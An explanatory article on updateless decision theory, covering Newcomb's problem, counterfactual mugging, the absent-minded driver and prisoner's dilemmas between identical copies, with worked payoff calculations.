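# Copies and other agents in updateless decision theory

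## What updateless decision theory tells an agent to do

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what its choices will lead to. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. UDT's core instruction is to follow the plan that looked best before any observations, rather than choose again after each one.

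Most of the puzzles behind updateless decision theory (UDT) involve more than one run of the same mind, such as when an agent meets its own copy or a predictor who has already worked out what the agent will do. UDT gives clear answers in these cases. Much harder cases involve other agents who choose for themselves and who may be predicting the first agent while it tries to predict them.

### Utility, policies and games

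Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \text{ if } a)\,U(o)$$

The words "if a" matter more than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. Decision theorists agree that he is wrong, but they disagree about cases where a state of the world is correlated with an act and not caused by it.

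A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might receive. "Take an umbrella if the sky is dark, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and an agent can compare their expected utilities before it looks at the sky.

This payoff table shows the results of two agents' actions in the prisoner's dilemma, with numbers from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). The first number in each cell is the row player's utility and the second is the column player's.

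| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. Defecting dominates cooperating here, since it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this table, since a player who switches to cooperating while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation. The dominance argument assumes that the other player's action stays fixed when one's own changes, which is doubtful if the other player is an exact copy.

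### Newcomb's problem

The same doubt arises with only one player in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

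Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the probabilities of outcomes conditional on the act, so a good outcome counts in favour of an act even if the act is only a sign of it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The causal calculation uses a fixed probability *p* that the box is full. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so the agent takes both whatever *p* is.

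In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box generally end up with more money. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Some also accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person would cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, but they hold that the act itself is still irrational. UDT doesn't evaluate the act separately from the policy, so if taking one box is part of the best policy, it is also the rational act.

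### Dai's proposal

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, *S*. The algorithm has a string of bits, *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string, *Y*. Dai then asks what difference it makes if *S*, on input *X*, returns *Y* instead of some other string *Z*.

Some of the difference is easy to trace. Any program that calls *S* as a subroutine with input *X* will receive *Y* instead of *Z* and continue running with that value. These effects are the computational consequences of *Y*.

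A wider class, the logical consequences, also covers programs that never call *S*. Suppose a program calls *S′*, whose code differs from that of *S* but whose output is always the same given the same input. The choice of *Y* then also helps determine how this program runs. The connection may be partial, as when *S′* returns only the first bit of the output of *S* or agrees with *S* on only some inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other.

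Newcomb's predictor resembles the far calculator. She has computed the output of the agent's decision procedure, so when the agent evaluates "take one box", it should suppose that she got the same result and that the box is full. The agent should not reason this way about a mere correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not compute anybody's decision. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong writer AlephNeil concludes that a UDT agent would therefore smoke, because UDT treats the agent's program as not yet written and drops the supposed link between lesion and choice. One reader replied that reframing the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating. The objection has some force, since a lesion that altered the agent's program would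 have altered what makes the choice.

To extend these consequences from abstract computations to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program, called a world program, that runs *S* somewhere inside it. Each place where *S* runs, including inside a predictor, is an instance of the agent. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so its designer gives *S* a list of candidates, ⟨*P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, …⟩, and a utility function over their execution histories, ⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃, …⟩, which are the full records of what happens when the programs run. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, the utility function simplifies to a probability for each program and a separate utility for each history.

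On receiving *X*, the algorithm examines the listed programs. For each possible output *Y* it estimates how they would run if *S* returned *Y* on *X*. Dai assigns this step to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which he leaves unspecified. The subroutine yields a probability distribution, Pr*ᵧ*, over combinations of histories, and the algorithm returns the output with the highest expected utility:

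$$Y^{*}=\arg\max_{Y}\sum_{\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle}\Pr\nolimits_{Y}(\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle)\;U(\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle)$$

The input *X* determines which calls to *S* the agent is deciding, but the agent does not use it as evidence for deleting programs from the list. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil summarises the agent as maximising unconditional expected utility, which means it uses the probabilities it held before the evidence (its prior) rather than those it would hold afterwards (its posterior). The 2009 rule (UDT1) does this for the single input received, while Dai's 2010 revision (UDT1.1) picks a whole policy at once.

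### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised the case that best separates UDT from its rivals in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, the usual name for a reliable predictor in these problems, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega is honest, the game happens once, and the agent learns of it only after the toss. The problem is whether the agent should pay when the coin has landed tails.

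At that point the $10,000 is out of reach, so paying looks absurd. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

Dai writes the problem as a short world program and swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for the $100 on heads. The agent starts with $100. If the coin is heads, the program calls *S* with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if *S* returns "give $100". If the coin is tails, the program runs a prediction routine on *S*, also with the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the routine returns "give $100". With a perfect predictor and utility equal to money, the final balances are as follows.

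| | On input "heads", *S* gives $100 | On input "heads", *S* refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | $0 | $100 |
| Coin lands tails | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

The averages differ by Nesov's $4,950. Suppose the agent receives the input "heads". An agent that updates in the usual way ignores the tails row, compares $0 with $100 and keeps its money. Under Dai's rule, the agent still counts the tails row, because the tails run also contains a calculation of what *S* does on "heads". The agent's output therefore affects the tails run, whichever way the coin fell.

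This works even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Let *q* be the probability that the routine predicts payment if *S* would pay, and *r* the probability that it predicts payment if *S* would refuse. Paying then yields an average of 50 + 5,000*q* dollars, and refusing yields 100 + 5,000*r*. Paying is better if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.01, so at these stakes the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

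A UDT agent still takes evidence into account. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. As someone draws them one by one, the agent states the probability that each will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards it for accuracy. The agent's output on the input "one red so far" affects only the runs that begin with a red ball. Runs that begin with white never call *S* with that input, and nothing in them predicts what it would return, so they add the same amount to the total for every possible answer and don't affect which answer is best. In the runs that begin with red, the next ball is red four times in nine, so 4/9 gets the best average score. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same number. The two methods differ only when something in the worlds that the evidence seems to rule out depends on what the agent does in this one.

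That can happen without a superhuman predictor. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a Low card, Bob will say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards and Bob knows it, he can infer that any card she doesn't show is High. She then loses $1 each time she draws a High card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents per game, so a UDT agent keeps a Low card hidden.

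Soares and Fallenstein offer a general argument for choosing in this way. An agent that selects policies can always select the one an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent cannot always follow the best policy. Selecting policies therefore never does worse when evaluated by the prior. It remains an open question why policies should be evaluated by the prior. One reader of Nesov's post asked why anyone would use an old prior when a current posterior is available, and a person who has already lost the toss can accept the table above and still ask this. Pointing to average winnings cannot answer this person, who disputes that the average is relevant.

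The advice to pay also depends on how likely the agent judged each predictor to be before meeting any. In the same discussion, a reader imagined a counterpart to Omega who pays $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega. If the prior probability of meeting the counterpart is *p* and that of meeting Omega is 1 − *p*, being ready to pay is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and being ready to refuse is worth 10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. *Embedded Agency* goes further, saying that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

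### Logical uncertainty

Even with an agreed prior, the agent in the mugging must use its "mathematical intuition" to estimate what the prediction routine will return, because it may have the routine's full code and still not know the output. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation rather than about facts of the world. Someone who has not looked at a tossed coin lacks a fact, while someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of a number lacks only the time or the means to calculate it. Standard probability theory handles the coin well but the digit badly, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

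The agent also has trouble reasoning about its own output, because *S* is a fixed program that can return only one string on input *X*. To compare *Y* with *Z*, the agent must ask what would follow if *S* returned a string that it mathematically cannot return. Ordinary conditioning doesn't work here, because that event has probability zero and the result is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein judged in 2015 that neither logical uncertainty nor this kind of supposition had a satisfactory theory. Dai had listed logical uncertainty as an open problem from the start, and he described expected utility as a placeholder until the right treatment was found. The lack of a theory matters little in small examples, where a person can read the world program and see where the output goes. It matters more when the program contains another reasoner whose conclusions are hard to trace.

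Two related theories share the idea that an agent chooses the result of a computation. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky extended causal networks to represent correlated computations and treated the decision-maker as one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of a fixed mathematical function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses their original definition as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality.

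## Which problems an agent can solve by its own calculation

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent can calculate its average winnings from its own policy and the odds of the coin. Omega also affects the outcome, but it follows a fixed rule that depends only on what the agent would do, so the mugging is a single-agent problem. The agent's expected utility is therefore a function V(π) of its policy π alone. The agent can compare V for different policies and choose the policy with the highest value, although in a large problem the search may take an impractical amount of time.

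In an interactive problem the function has another argument. Somebody else chooses a policy σ, perhaps after thinking about what the first agent will do, and the first agent's expected utility is V(π, σ). Take the prisoner's dilemma with the utilities used earlier. Suppose the row player cooperates with probability *p* and the column player with probability *q*, and each makes a separate random draw. The row player's expected utility is then

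$$V(p,q)=2pq+3(1-p)q+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p+2q$$

If *q* stays the same whatever the row player does, cooperating can lower its payoff by one unit, so it should defect. If *q* always equals *p*, the formula becomes 1 + *p*, so it should cooperate. The row player can't tell which case applies from the payoff table alone. It also has to know how *q* varies with *p*, which an interactive problem doesn't specify.

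UDT has a place for this missing information. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the expected utility of a mapping *f* from inputs to outputs as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the history *E* if the agent implements *f*. The algorithm finds the best mapping before it looks at any input, and afterwards it only has to look up the answer. The formula covers every problem in which the agent can fill in *M*. For the mugging, anyone can do so by reading the world program. If the histories contain a rival whose decision depends on a forecast of *f*, the formula still looks the same, but nobody has said where the values of *M* come from.

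### A game with one player

Game theorists already had a model of problems in which only one policy has to be chosen. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing on LessWrong as cousin_it, 2014) proposed it as a simplified version of Dai's theory. The model is a tree in which play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, and every leaf has a utility. At each of the other nodes, either the player picks the branch or chance does, with known probabilities.

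The player may not know exactly where in the tree it is, so the model groups decision nodes that the player can't tell apart into information sets. A behavioural strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set, and the player randomly draws a new action from that distribution every time it reaches the set. In UDT's terms, an information set corresponds to an input and a behavioural strategy to a policy. Slepnev takes the strategy with the highest expected utility as the solution of the game.

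Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, write out that expected utility in full:

$$U(\mu)=\sum_{z} u(z)\prod_{k}\mu(a_k\mid I_k)$$

Here *z* runs over the leaves, *u*(*z*) is the utility of a leaf, and the product multiplies the probabilities of all the actions on the path to it. Each probability is a constant at a chance node and one of the numbers in the player's strategy μ at a decision node. The expression is therefore a polynomial in those numbers, and no other player's probabilities appear in it. Tewolde and colleagues also prove the converse, that any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected utility of some one-player game. In the multiplayer games in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), however, each player has a separate strategy.

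The mugging can be drawn as a small tree with the coin toss at the root. One branch leads to the node where Omega asks for the $100, and the other to the node where Omega simulates the agent being asked. The agent can't tell these nodes apart, so they share an information set. If it pays with probability *p*, its average winnings are 0.5 × (−100*p*) + 0.5 × 10,000*p* = 4,950*p* dollars, which is highest at *p* = 1. Slepnev notes that some people dislike giving the simulation a decision node, because it raises awkward questions about what counts as an observation. He also finds the tree too coarse for a variant in which Omega uses the result of a long calculation instead of a coin, since the agent could in principle do the calculation itself to check the result.

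### The absent-minded driver

In the mugging, any one play passes through only one of the agent's two nodes. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) gives a harder case, in which one play can pass through both. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get there he has to take the highway and leave at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he must spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

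Both intersections belong to one information set, so the driver needs one rule for both. If the rule is to exit he gets 0, and if it is to continue he gets 1. No deterministic rule takes him home. But if he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, he averages 1.25. More generally, suppose he continues with probability *p*. He exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − *p*, gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reaches the motel with probability *p*²:

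$$V(p)=0\cdot(1-p)+4\cdot p(1-p)+1\cdot p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. The driver does best if he exits one time in three.

The driver has to randomise on the road. If he tossed his coin in the bar and stuck to the result, he would only be choosing between always exiting and always continuing, and his average payoff could be no more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at the decision points never beats the best deterministic strategy unless some path visits the same information set twice. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Scott Garrabrant objected that one shouldn't assume an agent can randomise, since a deterministic program can't do so without an outside source of randomness. But he was content to treat a randomising agent as a deterministic one with free use of a coin.

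In the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai writes the case as a world program that calls *S* up to twice, with a different random string each time. The payoff is 0 if the first call returns "EXIT", 4 if only the second does, and 1 if neither does. *S* averages the payoff over all possible strings and finds that it should return "EXIT" for a third of them.

### Second thoughts at the intersection

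The case became famous because the plan looks wrong once the driver is on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth 1. He has learned nothing, since he always knew he would come to an intersection, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict. One is to keep to an optimal plan unless one's information or preferences change. The other is to maximise expected payoff, given one's beliefs, whenever one acts.

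Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues two times in three reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so at any given intersection he puts the probability α of being at the first at 0.6. He might then look for the *p* that maximises

$$\alpha(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3p)$$

where 4 − 3*p* is his expected payoff if he is already at the second intersection. With α = 0.6 the best *p* is 1/3, half of what he planned. But if he really continues with probability 1/3 at both intersections, he averages 1 rather than 4/3.

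Part of the mistake is that he holds α fixed while varying the policy that determines it. A reader of Dai's post put in the correct dependence, α = 1/(1 + *p*), which turns the expression into (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). This is highest at about *p* = 0.53, which earns only about 1.28 per trip. The same reader saw that this still fails because a trip that reaches both intersections is counted twice in the average but pays only once. The expression equals 2V(*p*)/(1 + *p*), where 1 + *p* is the average number of intersections the driver reaches, so maximising it favours leaving early.

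The driver can reason soundly at the intersection if he treats his present choice as a single choice and holds his behaviour at the other intersection fixed. Let him continue there with probability *p*. If he is at the first intersection, continuing rather than exiting gains him 4 − 3*p*. If he is at the second, it loses him 3. Weighted by the chances of being at each, the average gain is

$$\frac{(4-3p)-3p}{1+p}=\frac{4-6p}{1+p}$$

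This is zero at *p* = 2/3, so a driver who follows the plan has no reason to depart from it. Tewolde and colleagues study equilibria of this kind. Aumann, Hart and Perry had already concluded in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are consistent.

In his post of the same name, Dai finds their solution unnecessarily complicated. In some problems, several policies pass this kind of test but only one of them is the best plan. Without randomisation, no policy passes it in the driver's case, because he prefers to do the opposite of what he expects to do at the other intersection. Dai proposes that the driver remember the plan, or work it out again, and then carry it out.

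That answer never uses the probability of being at the first intersection, because under UDT the driver doesn't need it to choose the policy. A commenter on the post thought this was a defect, since the driver surely has some degree of belief about where he is. He can still have one under UDT, and may need it if somebody offers him a bet on his location.

A more basic objection is that the problem is badly posed. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no path meets the same information set twice, in which case the paradox can't arise. This may well be the better model for a human driver, but it is harder to accept for a computer program. A world program can call the same subroutine twice with the same input, and a theory for such programs has to cover that case.

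### When other people are present

A single policy may direct many agents. Piccione and Rubinstein cite Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the "player" is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act on instructions at different moments. The absent-minded driver could be two drivers with identical instructions, and the calculation would be the same. Tewolde and colleagues apply the idea to software. Many users may run the same source code, or somebody may test it in a simulation before deploying it, and it can be useful to treat all the runs as one agent that doesn't share memories between them. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) notes that theorists also represent teams this way. Slepnev treats the several people in Psy-Kosh's problem, a puzzle about separate decisions on behalf of a group, as one player.

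A problem also doesn't become interactive just because strangers take part in it. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has one chance in 1,000 of winning $500. Someone who buys a ticket with probability *p* expects to gain −0.5*p* dollars. Even if a million other people hold tickets, nothing they do changes that figure.

An opponent can also be part of a single-agent problem if the agent knows the opponent's program. Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma show the difference. In all three, the row player's payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*q*.

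| Column player | *q* | Row's expected utility | Best *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that cooperates nine times in ten | 0.9 | 2.8 − *p* | 0 |
| An identical copy with the same input | *p* | 1 + *p* | 1 |
| A person who chooses for herself | Not given | 1 − *p* + 2*q* | Depends on how *q* varies with *p* |

A predictor that runs the agent's own program falls in the same category as the copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right only 75% of the time. She might toss a coin and, on heads, fill the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent that takes one box with probability *p* finds the box full with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*. Its expected winnings are 251,000 + 499,000*p*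 dollars, so it should take one box and expect $750,000.

Their general model also allows looser connections. It contains "dependants", which are parts of the environment, possibly other agents, whose policies depend on the agent's. A dependence function *F* maps the agent's policy to each dependant's policy. If *F* returns the agent's own policy, the dependant is in effect a copy. Whatever *F* is, the agent can substitute *F*(π) for the missing argument σ, so V(π, σ) becomes V(π, *F*(π)), a function of π alone.

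Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a prisoner's dilemma after a bank robbery. A drug makes Theodora decide twice, without remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Let Dorothea cooperate with probability *p* and Theodora with probability *F*(*p*) each time she wakes. Dorothea's expected utility then simplifies to

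$$3F(p)^2+2(1-p)$$

If *F*(*p*) = √(0.8*p* + 0.1), this equals 2.3 + 0.4*p*, and Dorothea should always cooperate. If *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³, another dependence function that Cooper and colleagues consider, she should cooperate with probability of about 0.88. Although Theodora is a separate person with her own interests, each version is a single-agent problem for Dorothea because she is given *F*.

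An agent rarely has such a function for a real rival. Suppose Theodora tries to predict Dorothea's policy and choose the best reply to it. Dorothea must then predict a reply that depends on Theodora's prediction of her. If each twin simulated the other in full, including the other's simulation, neither would finish.

The boundary between single-agent and interactive problems depends partly on what an agent knows and can compute. Theodora is also a system obeying fixed laws, so one could treat her choice as a fact that Dorothea hasn't yet calculated, and every interactive problem as a single-agent problem with a hard calculation inside. This is difficult to apply, because Dorothea needs to know more than Theodora's actual choice. She needs to know what Theodora would do under each policy Dorothea might adopt, including those she won't adopt, and UDT has no settled way to reason about outputs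 a program doesn't produce. Dorothea could assign probabilities to Theodora's policies instead. But if Theodora reasons in the same way, she is assigning probabilities to Dorothea's policies, and each twin has to start by assuming something about the other.

### Simple and general UDT

Drawing the game tree also requires knowing every place where the agent acts. In a LessWrong discussion, Slepnev used the name "simple UDT" for the theory when the agent knows the possible histories and the location of every instance of itself within them. He considered it the complete and correct solution for such problems, but admitted that it can look trivial, since it amounts to treating the whole situation as a one-player game and playing the best strategy. People who approach the driver's problem through ordinary decision theory nevertheless get confused about the probability of being at each intersection,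 which simple UDT deliberately leaves out. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), Slepnev describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as the special case with one player who never forgets anything.

Slepnev calls the theory "general UDT" when nobody has marked the agent's instances. He illustrates it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. An engineer wants to write a program for a computer built inside the automaton that will move robot arms to bring about the states she prefers. The starting state may contain several computers that run the program, possibly with different architectures. She gives the program a complete description of the starting state, so it has no uncertainty about facts, but it still has to discover which patterns of cells are running it and what would follow from each of its possible outputs. Reasoning about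 cause and effect helps little, because some automata can run equally well in either direction. Slepnev suggests giving the program a description of its own code so that it can search for itself, but he regards most of general UDT as unsolved, mainly because of logical uncertainty and limits on computation. His 2014 post had already set aside one such case, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can work out its predictor's forecast.

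The answer in a solved example therefore depends heavily on choices the programmer makes before the calculation begins. When she writes *S* in two places in a world program, she has decided that the agent is in both. One of Dai's readers worried that this could beg the question. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best policy is to cooperate if she uses *S* for both players, but to defect if she uses *S* for one and an unrelated program for the other. Simple UDT gives the right answer to either problem, but she can't use it to find out which one describes the situation.

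### Planning for someone else

Dai had stated a limit of this kind in 2009, in a discussion of time inconsistency, which occurs when an agent makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it. He wrote that UDT seemed to solve every such case with one agent, but that it was still an open problem what UDT agents would do in multi-player games. He thought the solution needed a theory of logical uncertainty that would show how different agents' decisions are correlated. Another participant found the claim odd, since the ordinary time inconsistencies in game theory all involve several agents. Dai replied that he had been thinking of Newcomb's problem, the counterfactual mugging, the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a sleeper who doesn't know how many times she has woken.

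Dai's critic had a point about scope, because in economics broken plans matter most in threats, promises and bargains, which all need a second party with goals of its own. Dai could still claim a single method for all four of his puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, which had been in print since 1969. A later post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, leaves open how two UDT agents could predict and trust each other.

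A contributor to another LessWrong discussion explained why the difficulty is hard to remove. UDT in effect passes each decision back to an imagined agent at a planning stage, who has not yet seen anything and does an ordinary expected utility calculation. This works well when there is one planner, such as the driver in his bar, but some situations seem to have several. In the prisoner's dilemma, one planner sets *p* to maximise 1 − *p* + 2*q* and the other sets *q* to maximise 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Neither can choose the other's number, so the usual problems of game theory arise again at the planning stage. But if both players run the same program on the same input, there is only one planner, and a single choice sets both numbers.

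## Identical copies with identical information

The clearest case of two players with a single planner is a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies who play once, can't communicate, and want money only for themselves. In Hofstadter's version, from *Metamagical Themas* (1985), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

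Written as a world program in the manner of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the game takes only a few lines:

```
def P():
    first = S("prisoner's dilemma")
    second = S("prisoner's dilemma")
    return payoffs(first, second)
```

The string in quotation marks is the agent's entire input. *P* calls *S* twice with that string, and *S* is deterministic, so it returns the same output both times. Two of the four cells in the payoff table therefore cannot occur, because they require the two outputs to differ.

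| | Second call returns "cooperate" | Second call returns "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| First call returns "cooperate" | 3, 3 | 0, 5 (cannot occur) |
| First call returns "defect" | 5, 0 (cannot occur) | 1, 1 |

The agent therefore compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. It doesn't need to know which copy it is, because both copies get the same amount in each outcome that can occur. Labeling one copy "the first player" would give the copies different inputs, and this comparison would no longer be enough.

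Copies with their own sources of random numbers can act differently while following one policy, and then all four cells are possible again. If each copy cooperates with probability *p*, each expects

$$3p^2+5p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+3p-p^2$$

Each copy's average payoff rises steadily from $1 at *p* = 0 to $3 at *p* = 1, so randomising doesn't help. But if a lone defector got $10 instead of $5, the copies would do best to cooperate with probability 2/3, for an average of about $3.67 each.

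In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia Dilemma, identical players can't win anything unless they randomise. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and a billion dollars goes to the sender if exactly one telegram arrives. Copies with a deterministic policy would send twenty telegrams or none. If each copy rolls a die to send with probability 1/20, there is a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives, which gives each copy slightly less than a 2% chance of the money. If their policy were to send even when the die comes up "don't send", on the grounds that they then have nothing to lose, all twenty would send and nobody would win.

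### The argument for cooperating

The case for cooperating with an exact copy rests on three premises:

1. Both runs compute the same function on the same input.
2. When the agent decides, it settles the output of that function, and not only the movement of one body.
3. The agent should value each option by what holds if that option is the function's output.

The agent gets $3 if the output is "cooperate" and $1 if it is "defect", so it should cooperate. The argument doesn't require the copies to like each other or to count as one person, and it holds even if each copy cares only about its own bank account.

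With exact copies, the description of the problem guarantees that both runs compute the same function. Hofstadter tried to get the same result for people who aren't copies, from their rationality alone. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, he described asking twenty friends by letter to each choose a single move, C or D, to play against the other nineteen. If everyone chose C, each would earn $57, and if everyone chose D, each would earn $19. He argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, all good reasoners will reach it independently, so they need only ask which letter would be better for everyone to choose. He called such people superrational if they also expect the others to reason this way, expect the others to expect it of them, and so on without end.

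Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector, Scott Buresh, had noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. Assuming he was typical, he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate, and calculated his best reply to that number. As Hofstadter observes, this calculation favours defecting whatever the estimate, because it treats the others' choices as fixed. Buresh had used his own inclinations to predict the others' choices, but hadn't accounted for them making the same calculation.

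Hofstadter's argument would also have a gap even if his friends had all reasoned alike, because good reasoners might all choose D. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Getting from "we will all send the same letter" to "send C" requires valuing each letter by what happens if everyone sends it, which is the third premise again.

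With exact copies, we at least don't have to assume that rational agents all reach the same conclusion, because a program matches its copy just as reliably when it reasons badly as when it reasons well. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, points out that two prisoners may be alike because they share the same irrational habits.

### Control at a distance

The claim that an agent settles the output of both runs can sound like a belief in magic, because the copies could be too far apart for a signal to pass between them before the game ends. Hofstadter anticipated the charge of voodoo and answered it with the example of two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who each divide 507 by 13. Before she finishes, the girl can say that if 49 turns out to be the right answer, the boy will get 49 too, and she can say this without supposing that her work affects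 his.

He thinks the argument holds even when the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes. If the envelopes contain answers to the division problem and the girl corrects her own answer from 49 to 39, she changes her beliefs about the numbers in the envelopes, though the numbers themselves stay the same. In the same way, a player who realizes that reasoning leads to C should revise her beliefs about what the others have written.

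It would be misleading to say that one copy controls the other, because a single calculation determines what both do and each machine moves only its own arm. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky summarizes the theory in one suitably cautious sentence, which says that an agent should choose *as though* it controlled the output of an abstract computation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also turn the objection against causal decision theory. In a deterministic world, an agent that follows causal decision theory can perform only one action, yet it chooses by imagining several. They argue that any principled reason to deny that an agent controls its decision function would also be a reason to deny that it controls its own body. This goes too far, because even in a deterministic world, an agent's deliberation causes its own arm to move but not its copy's. A causal theorist can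 therefore make a principled distinction between the two, but she still has to explain why an agent should count only what its deliberation causes when it values its options.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The philosopher David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if the other doesn't take his thousand. A prisoner gets $1,001,000 if only he takes the thousand, $1,000,000 if neither does, $1,000 if both do, and nothing if only the other does. The outcomes are ranked in the same order as in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

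Each prisoner is offered a sure thousand, and nothing he does can affect whether he gets the million. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on a prediction instead of on the other prisoner's choice. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the money depends on some process from which a person could have predicted the choice. The best such process is building a replica of the agent, putting it in the same situation and watching what it does. But a fellow prisoner is already a replica, though perhaps a poor one. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner serves as the other's predictor.

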